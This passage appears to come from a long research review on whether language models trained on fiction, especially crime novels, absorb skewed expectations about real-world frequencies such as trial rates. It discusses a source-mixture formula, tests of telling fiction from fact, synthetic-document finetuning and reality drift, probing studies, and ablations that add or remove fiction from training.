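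Larger models were clearly better at colours. None of these experiments measured whether they are also better at judging how often murders, arrests or trials happen. A frequency is harder to learn than a typical colour, because knowing the most common outcome isn't enough. A model that has learned that most defendants plead guilty could still put the share of trials at 2 percent or 30 percent.

### The mixture formula

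The effect of the prompt suggests a more exact way to describe what a model learns. Text comes from different kinds of source, and each has its own frequencies. A good predictor would estimate what kind of source it is looking at, then use the frequencies of that source. When it can't be sure, it should average:

P(outcome | prompt) = Σ P(source | prompt) × P(outcome | prompt, source)

The sum runs over every kind of source. The first term is the source weight, and the second is how often the outcome follows such a prompt in that kind of source.

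Suppose a model learns about trials from only two kinds of source, court records and fiction, and that 2 percent of cases go to trial in the records and 80 percent in fiction. The 2 percent is close to the federal record, but the 80 percent is invented for this example. If the model gives fiction a weight of 1 percent, it predicts a trial 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 2, or about 2.8, percent of the time. A weight of 10 percent gives 9.8 percent, and a weight of 60 percent gives about 49 percent. Each percentage point of weight on fiction adds 0.78 percentage points to the prediction, so a weight of about 2.6 percent is enough to make the prediction twice the true rate.

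The source weight itself depends on two things: how much of the training text comes from each source, and how well the prompt fits each one. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule gives

odds of fiction = (share of fiction ÷ share of everything else) × (probability of the prompt in fiction ÷ its probability elsewhere)

Suppose fiction makes up 1.9 percent of the training text, which is creative writing's share of cleaned web text, and an opening sentence is 50 times as likely in fiction as elsewhere. After that sentence, the weight on fiction rises from 1.9 to 49 percent, and the predicted chance of a trial rises to about 40 percent. A small share of the corpus can dominate a prediction when the prompt sounds like a story.

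A model that gave fiction no weight could also produce the 9.8 percent in the first example if it gave 43 percent of its weight to newspapers and a fifth of the cases they reported went to trial.

Theory supports this picture. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) argued that a model trained on a mixture of document types implicitly infers which type it is reading when it makes a prediction. A textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), derives the same rule as the best possible one for text drawn from such a mixture. It adds that training teaches the network a shortcut that approximates the result of Bayes' rule without working through it step by step. The shortcut inherits whatever assumptions the training mixture contained.

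In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) built a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 short articles without author labels and trained a small neural network to predict them. When he sampled new articles from the network, 31 percent fitted an A author, 33 percent fitted a B author, and 36 percent could only have come from the third type. He could identify the author's type with 98 percent accuracy from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he set that state to the average for A articles, 89 percent of the resulting text was consistent with A.

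The network had learned which statements belong together rather than a single account of which were true, and it picked a set according to what it had already seen. If A stands for court records and B for crime novels, this is the behavior the mixture formula describes. Real text is much messier than lists of statements, but *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) found signs that full-sized models also use context to infer whether a writer belongs to a truthful group.

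If a prompt gives no clue to its source, a model should weight each source by its share of the training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar situation by training models on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the incorrect solutions all followed a single false rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5 and 48.8 percent of the probability shared between the two, close to the even split in the training text. When the errors were random, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59 percent.

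Crime fiction is more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because novelists keep making the same mistake about courts, sending too many cases to trial. Krestnikov's result suggests that next-word training has no general tendency to filter out a shared convention just because it is false. But one of his false rules, which corrupted only the first step of a calculation, did lose some ground to the correct answer. His problems also contained no clue about which solution to trust, whereas novels usually contain plenty.

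### When the skew should appear

An ideal predictor would keep its sources apart, so fiction would do little harm to its predictions about court records. Given a line from a court's table of case outcomes, it would put almost no weight on fiction and predict a trial about 2 percent of the time. It would correctly predict a dramatic ending for a passage about a detective staring at the rain, because such text continues that way.

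The problem arises when a prompt isn't clearly fiction or nonfiction. "He was arrested for burglary in March. Six months later," could open a news report, a legal case study, a novel or the plot summary of a film. With a short prompt like this, the model gives weight to several sources, and its prediction is an average that describes none of them. Even official formatting doesn't always identify the source, since a thriller can contain a realistic police report.

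If this account is right, the skew should be largest for prompts that are short, ambiguous or written like a scene, and it should shrink as the prompt includes more factual detail. Many people describe their problems to a chatbot as stories, with characters, a conflict and a cliffhanger. For example, "My landlord showed up last night with two men and told me I had until Friday" could also be the opening of a thriller.

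In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe a pretrained model as something like an author who can write many characters, real and fictional. Their example of its output before post-training is a passage in which Linda hopes an ex-colleague will recommend her for a job, but he secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. The passage turns an ordinary request into a small betrayal, as a short story would.

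Marks and colleagues argue that post-training makes the model favour one character, a helpful assistant, whenever a user asks something. This should reduce fiction's influence on answers to plain questions, since a careful adviser doesn't answer like a novelist. But a narrow clue can still shift the model's picture of who is speaking. The researchers cite a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as though it were still the 19th century. A suspenseful tone might similarly lead a model to answer as though cases went to trial as often as they do in thrillers, although the bird-name example doesn't test that.

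### Shared associations

So far, the frequencies within each source have stayed fixed, and fiction has distorted predictions only by receiving too much weight. Fiction may also change the frequencies the model learns for factual sources. A network stores everything it learns in the same parameters, so training on a novel can also change what the model predicts in a court report. Fiction would then alter the association between "arrest" and "trial" itself, and could distort predictions even when the prompt was plainly factual.

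Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) showed in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that this kind of spillover can happen. With a language model's help, they wrote 1,320 short texts that each contained one of 12 keywords. The texts ranged from plain facts to false claims, made-up situations and scrambled words. They trained models on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data. One text claimed that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, a model suggested vermilion as a colour for sand, polluted water and human skin.

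To measure the spillover, the researchers divided the keyword's probability after training by its probability before, and averaged this ratio over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Showing the model a text three times, spaced out among other training examples, was enough to produce a clear pattern. The spillover was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries after a text about colour. It was also generally weaker when the text was only placed in the prompt, which left the model's parameters unchanged. This difference suggests that the spillover came from changes in the parameters and not just from the model responding to nearby text.

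Surprise was the best predictor of spillover. Keywords that the model had given a probability below about one in a thousand spread into other prompts, and more predictable ones mostly did not. This weakens the analogy with crime fiction, because a jury in a courtroom novel is much less surprising than vermilion as the colour of joy, so any single trial scene should have little effect elsewhere. The second path would probably need a very large number of unsurprising scenes, each moving the association slightly, which Sun and colleagues did not test. They also measured the effect soon after training, whereas in a full pretraining run the model would go on to train on many more factual documents about sand, water or courts.

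To tell the two paths apart, researchers would have to track how a model's predictions change as a prompt becomes unmistakably factual. Suppose 80 percent of fictional cases go to trial, and fiction has raised the trial rate that a model predicts within court records from 2 to 5 percent. With a 10 percent weight on fiction, the model would predict a trial 12.5 percent of the time. A second model that still predicts 2 percent within court records, but puts a 13.5 percent weight on fiction, would give about the same prediction, so researchers couldn't distinguish the two from that prompt alone. If they added a court's letterhead, case numbers and a table of outcomes, the weight on fiction should fall towards zero in both models. The first model's prediction would then fall towards 5 percent and the second's towards 2 percent.

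Researchers could compare models trained with and without fiction. If the models differed on scenes but not on court tables, that would point to source weight. If they also differed on court tables, that would mean fiction had changed the shared associations. Comparing one model with official statistics wouldn't be enough, because news could also have raised its baseline expectations. Researchers would also need to check that the model responds to the letterhead, because a model that ignored it would look like one whose associations had been damaged.

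### Models that can recite the statistics

An obvious objection to this account is that models also train on court statistics. A good model may well give the official figure when asked what share of federal defendants go to trial, so it is unclear why it would rely on novels.

The mixture formula partly supports the objection. A question about percentages resembles text that reports percentages, so the formula should put most of the weight on factual sources. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) tested 11 models on population statistics in subjects such as health, personality and the labour market, and found that larger models gave more accurate estimates. But the models were far too confident. The ranges they gave as 95 percent certain contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. They did well on commonly discussed topics and worse on specialised health data.

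*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that language models "do not seem to internalize real-world statistics naturally". Models performed poorly overall on its benchmark, which tests whether they know how characteristics are distributed in real populations. Official tables can evidently appear in the training text without a model learning them.

A model that can state a probability may not act on it. A model told that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time can repeat the figure, but its simulated flips don't match it, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) found the same gap in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which was good at recognising which coin had produced a series of flips but bad at producing such a series. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*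 (2026) found that leading models could convert samples from one simple distribution to another without much trouble, and traced the problem to generating random numbers in the first place.

The gap also appears with human behaviour. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared asking a model directly for the distribution of a population's responses with having it play many individuals and adding up their answers. General-purpose models tended to be more accurate when asked directly, while models built to predict behaviour tended to do better by playing individuals. A general-purpose model could therefore give the correct trial rate but still send far too many defendants to trial when simulating a courthouse.

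These studies only partly answer the objection. They show that a model can give correct statistics and still behave in a skewed way, but the skew in its coin flips has nothing to do with novels. A researcher who finds that too many simulated court cases go to trial would still have to rule out a general weakness at sampling before blaming fiction.

*Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probabilities a model assigns to words estimate what text is likely to contain, and that anyone who wants the probability of a real event should ask the model to state it. On this view, if a model puts a jury in the next sentence of a story, that is a sound prediction about stories rather than a belief about the world. It becomes a mistake when someone relies on it as a forecast, such as a defendant who describes an arrest and asks what will probably happen next.

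The objection is therefore most convincing for figures that many documents repeat, such as the share of federal defendants who plead guilty, and much less convincing for things that few people count. Training data probably contains very few statistics on how often a witness confesses on the stand or how often a landlord's threat ends in violence, but a great many scenes of each.

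## How well models tell fiction from fact

A model could train on thousands of fictional trials and still give good advice about real ones if it recognised the stories as fiction and gave them little weight when answering questions about the real world. Models are very good at recognising famous fiction. It is much less clear whether they discount what stories imply about ordinary matters, such as how often the police solve a murder, because the available tests cover only names and single claims.

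### The real-or-fictional test

The most direct test is to ask. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, introduced a test of this kind, and Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a simpler version. They ask a model "Is Hogwarts real or fictional?" and begin its answer with "It is". They then look up the probabilities the model gives to the two possible next words and calculate

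p(real) = P("real") ÷ (P("real") + P("fictional"))

They average the result over three wordings of the question and three system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

Each fictional item has a real partner of the same type. Hogwarts is paired with Eton College, Gotham with Baltimore, and Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle. A second set of 24 pairs matches things the researchers made up with real ones, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The separation score is the average p(real) of the real items minus the average p(real) of the fictional or made-up ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the model can't tell them apart. A general tendency to answer "real" doesn't raise the score, because it raises both averages.

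Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 0.992 on known fiction and 0.938 on the made-up things. The second score is harder to interpret because no text describes a made-up thing like orrenite, whereas plenty of text describes Hogwarts as fictional. The model can judge orrenite only by its unfamiliar name. Some real minerals and small rivers also have unfamiliar names, and the test has no "don't know" option, so a high score here may mainly show that the model treats obscure names as invented.

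Models don't always use their ability to tell fiction from fact when they answer other questions. In *Contrastive Projection* (2026), the small model Phi-2 gave a height of 3,724 metres for the real Mount Cook and about 2,800 metres for the fictional Mount Silverhorn, with almost equal certainty. The paper's method found words such as "volcano" and "climbers" in the model's internal calculations for Mount Cook, but only numbers for Mount Silverhorn. The method can miss weak signals, so the model may have had other associations with Mount Silverhorn.

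Older models were also inconsistent about whole statements. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked nine models about 885 statements in several wordings, including "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" None was fully consistent, but most of the inconsistency concerned controversies and common misconceptions rather than the 83 statements about fiction.

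### How false documents change the scores

Researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example to see how it would behave in a situation they can't stage. In synthetic document finetuning, they generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and train the model on them. Sutradhar and Roger made 25 versions of Qwen3-8B this way, each trained on 10,000 documents about one claim. They also trained a single model on documents about many claims, putting each claim in a tag before its document so that the model would learn to accept whatever the tag contained.

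| Model | Separation, known fiction | Separation, made-up things | p(real) of made-up things |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false claim (average of 25) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many tagged claims | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

The models trained on one claim became much more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real, including names unrelated to the claim. Their average p(real) for real things also rose slightly, from 0.946 to 0.963.

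Nutter and colleagues found a much larger loss in a model's ability to recognize known fiction. They trained the larger Qwen3-14B on documents about an imaginary AI system with odd habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent, and the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* a 53 percent chance, up from 3 percent. The separation between real things and known fiction fell from 84.8 to 38.6 points out of 100, a loss the researchers call reality drift. The two studies used different models, documents and question wordings, so it isn't clear why their results for known fiction differ so much.

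The 55 percent figure probably overstates how readily the model would answer that Harry Potter exists. The formula compares only two possible answers, and the model would often have given a different one. For four of the seven wordings, the two answers together typically had less than 5 percent of the probability. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models reply freely and used another model to judge the replies. By this measure, Qwen3-14B treated known fiction as real 30 percent of the time after training, compared with 53 percent under the formula. For made-up things, the two methods nearly agreed, at 58 and 60 percent.

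### Grafting and the timing of training

Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents did so much damage because the model had already been through post-training. In a method they call grafting, they trained the earlier, pretrained version of the model on the documents, recorded how much each parameter changed, and added those changes to the finished assistant. The grafted model accepted the documents' claims at least as readily as the ordinary one. But it separated real things from known fiction by 63.0 points, compared with 38.6 for the ordinary model, and it gave Harry Potter a 25 percent chance of being real.

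They also ran the full sequence for one set of documents, training a pretrained model on the documents and then post-training it. This model treated the imaginary AI system as real but showed almost no reality drift. Its p(real) for made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a comparison model trained on ordinary web text instead. The post-training used 200,000 examples, which is much shorter than a commercial developer's.

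Models normally encounter novels during pretraining, so this last result is the most relevant one for fiction. It suggests that a corpus full of novels wouldn't by itself leave a model unsure whether Harry Potter exists. Experimenters should be careful, though, because training a finished assistant on stories might make it worse at telling fiction from fact, even if pretraining on the same stories would not.

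### Looking for truth inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations instead of its answers. Activations are the thousands of numbers the model computes as it processes a sentence. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on these numbers to predict something about the sentence, such as whether it is true.

Nutter and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary facts and applied it to statements that various things exist. After training on the false documents, the gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 30.0 to 9.7 points, or to 18.6 with grafting. This confirms that the distinction had blurred, but the probe mostly scored real things lower, whereas the question-based test had scored made-up things higher.

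A probe that detects true statements may not distinguish facts about the real world from facts within a story. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, collected true and false statements of five kinds, including facts within stories, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on any one kind also worked well on the other four, so the models tested apparently represent truth within a story much as they represent truth about the real world. The experiment compared true statements about Frodo with false ones, so it doesn't show that models confuse Frodo with real people. Ying and colleagues also found activation patterns specific to each kind of truth, which a model could use to distinguish fictional truths from real ones.

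*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that probes need a third category, "neither", for statements that are not true or false as far as the model can tell. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used a probe with this third category to study how firmly 21 open models separate true statements from the rest. They worked with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, in four types:

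- true, such as "The city of Surat is located in India"
- false, such as a statement that Palembang is in the Dominican Republic
- fictional, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"
- synthetic, with names a program made up, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"

The probe experiment had five steps:

1. Run every statement through the model and save its activations at the layer where true statements are easiest to separate from the others.
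2. Train a probe on just over half of the statements to separate the true ones from everything else, including some random noise.
3. Apply it to true statements that it hasn't trained on, and record which ones it accepts.
4. Relabel one group, such as the fictional statements, as true, and train a new probe with the same settings.
5. Count how many of the true statements that the first probe accepted the second one rejects. This share is the retraction rate.

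The new labels hardly moved the probe's dividing line, which should have moved a long way if fictional and true statements were mixed together inside the model. Typical retraction rates stayed below 2 percent for cities, 4 percent for medicines and 8 percent for words. Synthetic statements often caused at least as many retractions as fictional ones, but the differences were small and the groups differed in size. The city data had 700 fictional statements and 1,752 synthetic ones of the main type, so the relabelled synthetic group had more influence on the probe.

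Dies and colleagues then tried the same idea with prompts. They put 100 fictional or synthetic statements before a question about a true statement, and the model could answer that it was true, false or neither. The typical model rejected 27 percent of the true statements it had previously accepted when the prompt contained fictional statements about cities, and 51 and 53 percent when it contained the two kinds of synthetic statements. For word meanings, the figures were 34 percent for fiction and 49 and 67 percent for synthetic statements. The ordering was much the same when the baseline was a prompt with a list of true statements, so the presence of a list doesn't explain the ordering.

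Familiar fiction disturbs a model's judgments less than unfamiliar nonsense does, but 27 percent is still a lot. After reading about Bikini Bottom, a model may reasonably treat the next question as a joke too, and an answer of "neither" counted as a retraction. The probe experiment is more reassuring about what the model has stored. But the researchers retrained only the probe, not the model, so the result doesn't show what further training on fiction would do.

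### Learning facts about invented events

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied what models learn from training on invented events. They had GPT-4o invent about 100 events, outline the people, places and details in each, and turn the outlines into news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers kept only those it couldn't answer without seeing the documents. They then trained Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5 percent invented documents and 95 percent ordinary web text.

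After enough repetition, the models could reproduce the last 50 tokens of documents word for word. Well before then, they were getting better at multiple-choice questions about the events, although they had trained only on the documents. Larger models improved more. The models learned least from the outlines, even though the outlines listed the facts most plainly and the models had almost memorised them. Seeing a fact in several kinds of document seems to help a model use it elsewhere. Models also see the facts of a popular novel in several kinds of document, including the book, its reviews and its fan wiki.

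In one version, the researchers trained the models without any documents on a third of the events. Accuracy on questions about those events still rose almost as much as for events in the training text. The models may have learned what GPT-4o tends to invent and used that to guess the answers. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suspect that the invented events overlapped more than they had intended.

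If the first explanation is right, the models learned a general pattern from particular invented cases and applied it to new ones. That is roughly how a model would learn from crime novels that murders get solved. But the new cases were invented too, so the experiment doesn't show that the pattern affects beliefs about the real world. Scores on trivia questions about real facts fell slightly after training on the invented documents, and training on web text alone produced a similar decline. The documents were also closer to hoaxes than to novels, because they imitated news and reference works.

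### Invented detectives and real clearance rates

Someone can know that Sherlock Holmes never existed and still expect detectives to solve nearly every murder. That expectation is not a fact about one character but a general lesson that a reader might draw from many stories, even though none of them states it.

A reader can recognise a text as fiction without knowing which parts of it to discount. Khatun and Brown point out that the Harry Potter books add magic to the world but leave education and friendship mostly unchanged. Crime novels also contain real cities, real laws and plausible police ranks, and a model that ignored all of this would lose a lot of accurate information. But nothing in these novels indicates that the share of cases solved is invented.

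A name like Hogwarts is also almost enough on its own to determine the source weight in the mixture formula, so a separation score of 0.992 is weak evidence of how a model handles an ordinary question about an arrest.

The best evidence that models absorb unstated lessons comes from a study on a different subject. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but at most 1.2 percent of the reactions contained words naming the belief. The models then answered a questionnaire about other situations and kinds of response, choosing from six replies each time. They chose the reply matching the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time,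 up from 16.7 percent. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly before.

Another version presented the same sentences as the thoughts of a person called Sam, much as a novel reports its characters' thoughts. This version kept 75 to 81 percent of the effect in the three models tested. The models' judgments about Jordan, who never appeared in the training text, also changed.

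This makes it more plausible that a model could learn how courts work from stories, without reading any explicit claim about them. But the beliefs were about oneself, and the researchers further trained finished models on a narrow set of sentences. The effect also weakened when they mixed in reactions based on a different belief. Novels may agree much more about whether murders get solved than about whether people are lovable.

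No published study appears to have tested whether models learn from fiction how often things happen or what is customary, while still recognising that its characters are invented. Roland and So compared models trained with and without novels, but measured only how well they predicted missing words. Madhusudan and colleagues came closer, but they studied social associations rather than how often things happen in the world.

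A suitable test could use a real court system that the training corpus says little about, so that the model couldn't simply recite the statistics. Researchers would write two large sets of short stories set in its courts, with invented characters. In one set 80 percent of cases would go to trial, and in the other 20 percent, but no story would mention either figure. They would train one copy of a pretrained model on each set, put both through the same post-training, and ask three questions:

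- Is the detective in these stories real or fictional?
- In the stories, how many cases out of 100 went to trial?
- In that country last year, how many cases out of 100 went to trial?

Suppose both copies identify the detective as fictional and give roughly the right figures for the stories. If they also give the same answer about the actual country, they have discounted the fiction. If one answers 50 and the other 25, the stories have changed their expectations, even though both identify the characters as invented. The test needs the question about the stories because two copies that had learned nothing from them about the trial rate would also agree about the country.

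The same design would work for customs. Television characters often say that the police won't accept a missing person report until 24 hours have passed, although real police generally want to hear sooner. Researchers could vary how often an invented rule like this appears in the stories, then ask the model what a worried parent should do.

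## Experiments that add fiction to training

Three research groups have trained language models on different amounts or kinds of fiction. Two compared models trained with and without one part of the data (an ablation), and the third compared models trained on novels from different decades. None of the groups asked a model how often cases go to trial or how many murders the police solve, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models would answer those questions.

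### BERT with and without novels

Roland and So trained two copies of BERT from scratch on two billion words each. One copy, the Wiki Model, trained only on Wikipedia. The other, the Full Model, trained on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of self-published novels from Smashwords, roughly the same mixture as Google's original BERT. They kept a tenth of the articles and a tenth of the novels out of training, then hid one word at a time in 100-word passages from this unseen text and had each model guess it.

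| Unseen text | Wiki Model, correct guesses | Full Model, correct guesses | Wiki Model, loss | Full Model, loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Novels | 54% | 66% | 2.38 | 1.66 |
| Wikipedia | 65% | 63% | 1.72 | 1.88 |

Loss falls as the model gives the correct word a higher probability, so lower is better. The probability the Full Model gave the correct word was typically about twice the Wiki Model's on novels and about 15 percent lower on Wikipedia. Some of that small decline may be because the Full Model trained on a quarter less Wikipedia text, not because it trained on novels.

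If training on novels had badly distorted what the model expected of factual text, its predictions on Wikipedia should have worsened more than this. The result fits the idea that a model keeps what it learned from different sources fairly separate when it has plenty of context, and 100 words are usually enough to recognise an encyclopedia. But the scores average over every word, and most words are common ones. A model could be quite wrong about whether "convicted" or "acquitted" comes next without any visible change in its average.

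Even within Wikipedia articles, the Full Model predicted about 30 words better than the Wiki Model did. Many were pronouns, such as "you", "she" and "him", and others included "know", "want", "could", "something" and "eyes". It did worse on some first names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie". None of the words it predicted better names a crime, a court or a weapon. This is only weak evidence that novels didn't change what the model expects of crime, because the test for individual words favours common ones. Also, predicting "murder" better in Wikipedia articles wouldn't show what the model expects of murder cases.

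Roland and So also generated text with the models by repeatedly hiding words in a sentence and having the models fill them in until a new sentence emerged. They analysed a sample of fifty. About half of the Wiki Model's sentences concerned public affairs or natural history, and the rest read like entries in a database of popular culture. About half of the Full Model's sentences contained dialogue, including one in which a character blames someone "for dating people and killing the culprits", and another quarter described what characters did or thought.

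About three quarters of the Full Model's sentences resembled fiction, although novels made up only a quarter of its training text. Under the mixture formula, a model given no prompt should produce each kind of text in proportion to its share of the corpus. Novels probably have shorter sentences than Wikipedia, so fiction would account for more than a quarter of the sentences, but Wikipedia's sentences would have to be nine times as long to explain the whole difference. The sampling method also tends to favour common words, which may have pushed the output towards dialogue. Because the sample was small and the method of generating text was unusual, this result is only a hint that fiction can have a disproportionate effect on what a model writes when nothing in the prompt identifies the source.

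In the last part of the experiment, Roland and So looked at where training on novels had helped the model most. They ranked the unseen passages from novels by how much better the Full Model predicted them than the Wiki Model did, then read the top passage from each of fifty authors. All fifty passages had more than one character. Nearly all came from a turning point or climax in the story, and nearly all included at least one man and one woman.

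They describe these passages as charged with conflict between characters or with its relief, which covers much more than violence. In one of their examples, from a romance, a film star in hospital after a car accident persuades the man she loves to go home and rest. He clenches his jaw, gives in and offers to bring her dinner. Their category of high-stakes moments also includes first meetings between lovers, sex scenes and the discovery of clues.

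The paper doesn't report how often randomly chosen passages from the same novels have these features. Many pages of popular romances and thrillers put two characters in a tense situation, so a random sample might have looked similar. The ranking also favours text that is unlike Wikipedia, and dialogue is very unlike it. The finding shows that novels taught the model to predict tense encounters between people, but not that the model came to expect such encounters in life.

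Researchers could run a more direct test on the same pair of models by giving both the sentence "Six months after his arrest, his case ended in a ..." and comparing the probabilities each model gives to "trial" and "plea" as the missing word.

### Extra training on Norwegian fiction, nonfiction and news

The Norwegian government commissioned a much larger ablation because authors and publishers wanted payment for the use of their work to train AI. The National Library of Norway's *The Mímir Project* (2024) describes the results. The library and two universities trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 40 billion words, leaving out copyrighted books and most copyrighted newspapers. They then made nine copies and trained each for about 25 billion more words on a different selection of copyrighted text. They tested the copies on 28 language tasks and compared their average scores with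 the base model's.

| Text used in the extra training | Size in billions of words | Change in average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fiction books | 5.3 | −1.40% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.22% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.52% |
| Untranslated books and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.51% |

Fiction was the only addition that lowered the average score. The model with added fiction scored slightly lower than the base model despite training on about 16 percent more text.

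The average combines nine skills, from translation to detecting the mood of a review, and most of them have little to do with beliefs about the world. The library highlights two language results for the fiction model, which wrote the most varied text but had the worst grammar and punctuation. The team named this the "Jon Fosse paradox", after the Norwegian Nobel laureate whose novels are known for very long sentences with few full stops.

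Three of the skills are more relevant to the question: world knowledge (facts about history, geography, science and culture), commonsense reasoning, and fairness and truthfulness. Fairness and truthfulness form a single group, but they are different things, since a model could state facts accurately while treating men and women unequally, or the reverse.

The library ranked its four main models on each skill. It trained two from scratch, one on the base corpus and one on an extended corpus that added all the copyrighted text. The extended model ranked higher on all nine skills, including the three above. The other two started from Mistral, an existing and mostly English model. Their results on truthfulness are unclear, because the table of ranks puts the base version first for fairness and truthfulness and the extended version third, while the accompanying text puts the extended version in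 the lead. Neither comparison isolates fiction, because the extended corpus added novels, nonfiction and newspapers together.

The extended model also had the largest gain, 6.73 percent, even though its training text included the novels. Copyrighted fiction made up only about 6 percent of that corpus and was mixed with the other text. Fiction may therefore do no harm to these skills in an ordinary mixture. The loss of 1.40 percent came from a model trained only on fiction at the end. Such training should make a model give more weight to fiction whatever the prompt, so it might well do worse on exam questions without having learned anything false.

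Another problem is that the smaller collections were repeated more often, because every copy trained on the same number of words. The National Library of Norway reports more than five passes over the fiction and only about two over the newspapers. It acknowledges that the results might have been different if it had cut the larger collections to match the smaller ones, or had removed one kind of text at a time from the extended corpus and retrained from scratch. The team had six months for the whole project, and estimates that comparing these approaches would take about five times as much computing.

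None of the nine copies continued training on the base corpus alone, so some of the gain from newspapers may come from the extra training itself. The gap of 4.6 percentage points between the copies trained on fiction and nonfiction books avoids this problem, because both trained for equally long. The gap is fairly good evidence that nonfiction is more useful than fiction for standard language tasks. It is little evidence about what models expect of crime or courts, because a model's scores on punctuation and translation could change without changing its estimate of any base rate.

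### Bestsellers by decade

The experiment by Madhusudan and colleagues is the only one of the three with questions about crime. They grouped 593 bestselling novels by decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s, in a collection called BookPAGE, with 64 to 97 books per decade. They further trained three finished assistants, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B, separately on each decade's novels, producing 21 models to compare.

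To check whether the models had learned from the books, the researchers counted how many of the names and places in a model's replies also appeared in the novels. For the 1950s, the share rose from under 2 percent before training to 17 to 23 percent afterwards. Gemini learned about equally well from novels in Books3 and novels outside it, so it seems to have mattered little whether a novel was likely to have been in a model's earlier training data.

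#### Who the murderer is

When the prompt had the narrator finally catch a murderer, the murderer was a man in 75 percent of Llama's completions, 58 percent of Gemini's and 85 percent of Mixtral's, averaged over the decades, and a woman in 3 to 5 percent. Most of the remaining completions did not make the murderer's gender clear. Among all the completions that did, the murderer was a man in 92 to 97 percent.

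This is close to the real figure in American police records, where men make up roughly nine in ten of the homicide offenders whose sex is known. The models may slightly underestimate how many murderers are women, but the difference is too small to mean much with so many unclear completions. This result can't show where the models learned the pattern, because crime reports, court records and thrillers all contain far more male killers than female ones.

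Another analysis in the same paper makes it less likely that the answer came directly from the novels. The researchers analysed the 1950s books with an older technique that represents each word by the words that tend to appear near it. By this measure, "murderer" was more closely associated with words for women than with words for men. Yet the Llama and Mixtral models trained on those books each named a man in 88 percent of completions. One explanation is that women often appear near murderers in these novels as victims, wives or witnesses, and a language model, unlike a count of neighbouring words, can distinguish these roles from the murderer's. Another is that the models already expected murderers to be men and the novels didn't change that.

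The models show no common trend across the decades either. The share of Llama's completions with a female murderer rose from 2 percent (1 of 50) with 1950s novels to 12 percent (6 of 50) with 2010s novels. The share fell from 8 to 4 percent for Gemini and rose from 0 to 4 percent for Mixtral.

The prompt also limits what researchers can learn from the answers. It sounds like a detective novel, and it ends after the narrator has caught the murderer. Because the case is already solved, the answers can't show whether the model expects the police to solve most murders.

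#### Who defaces the monument

A second prompt, worded more like a news report, ends by saying that the person accused of defacing a public monument "was reportedly from the religion of", and the model completes the sentence. The table gives the percentage of completions in which the accused was Muslim.

| Novels used in training | Llama 3 | Gemini | Mixtral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1950s | 22 | 22 | 38 |
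| 1960s | 34 | 40 | 32 |
| 1970s | 18 | 32 | 34 |
| 1980s | 36 | 34 | 34 |
| 1990s | 26 | 20 | 44 |
| 2000s | 38 | 24 | 36 |
| 2010s | 48 | 32 | 42 |

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasise Llama's rise from 22 to 48 percent, and suggest that its jump from 26 to 38 percent in the 2000s reflects attitudes after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They also describe their trends as consistent across models, but the table barely supports this. Gemini's figure rose by 4 points in the 2000s and Mixtral's fell by 8. On average, Llama and Mixtral named Muslims more often in the three decades from 1990 on than in the four decades before, while Gemini named them less often.

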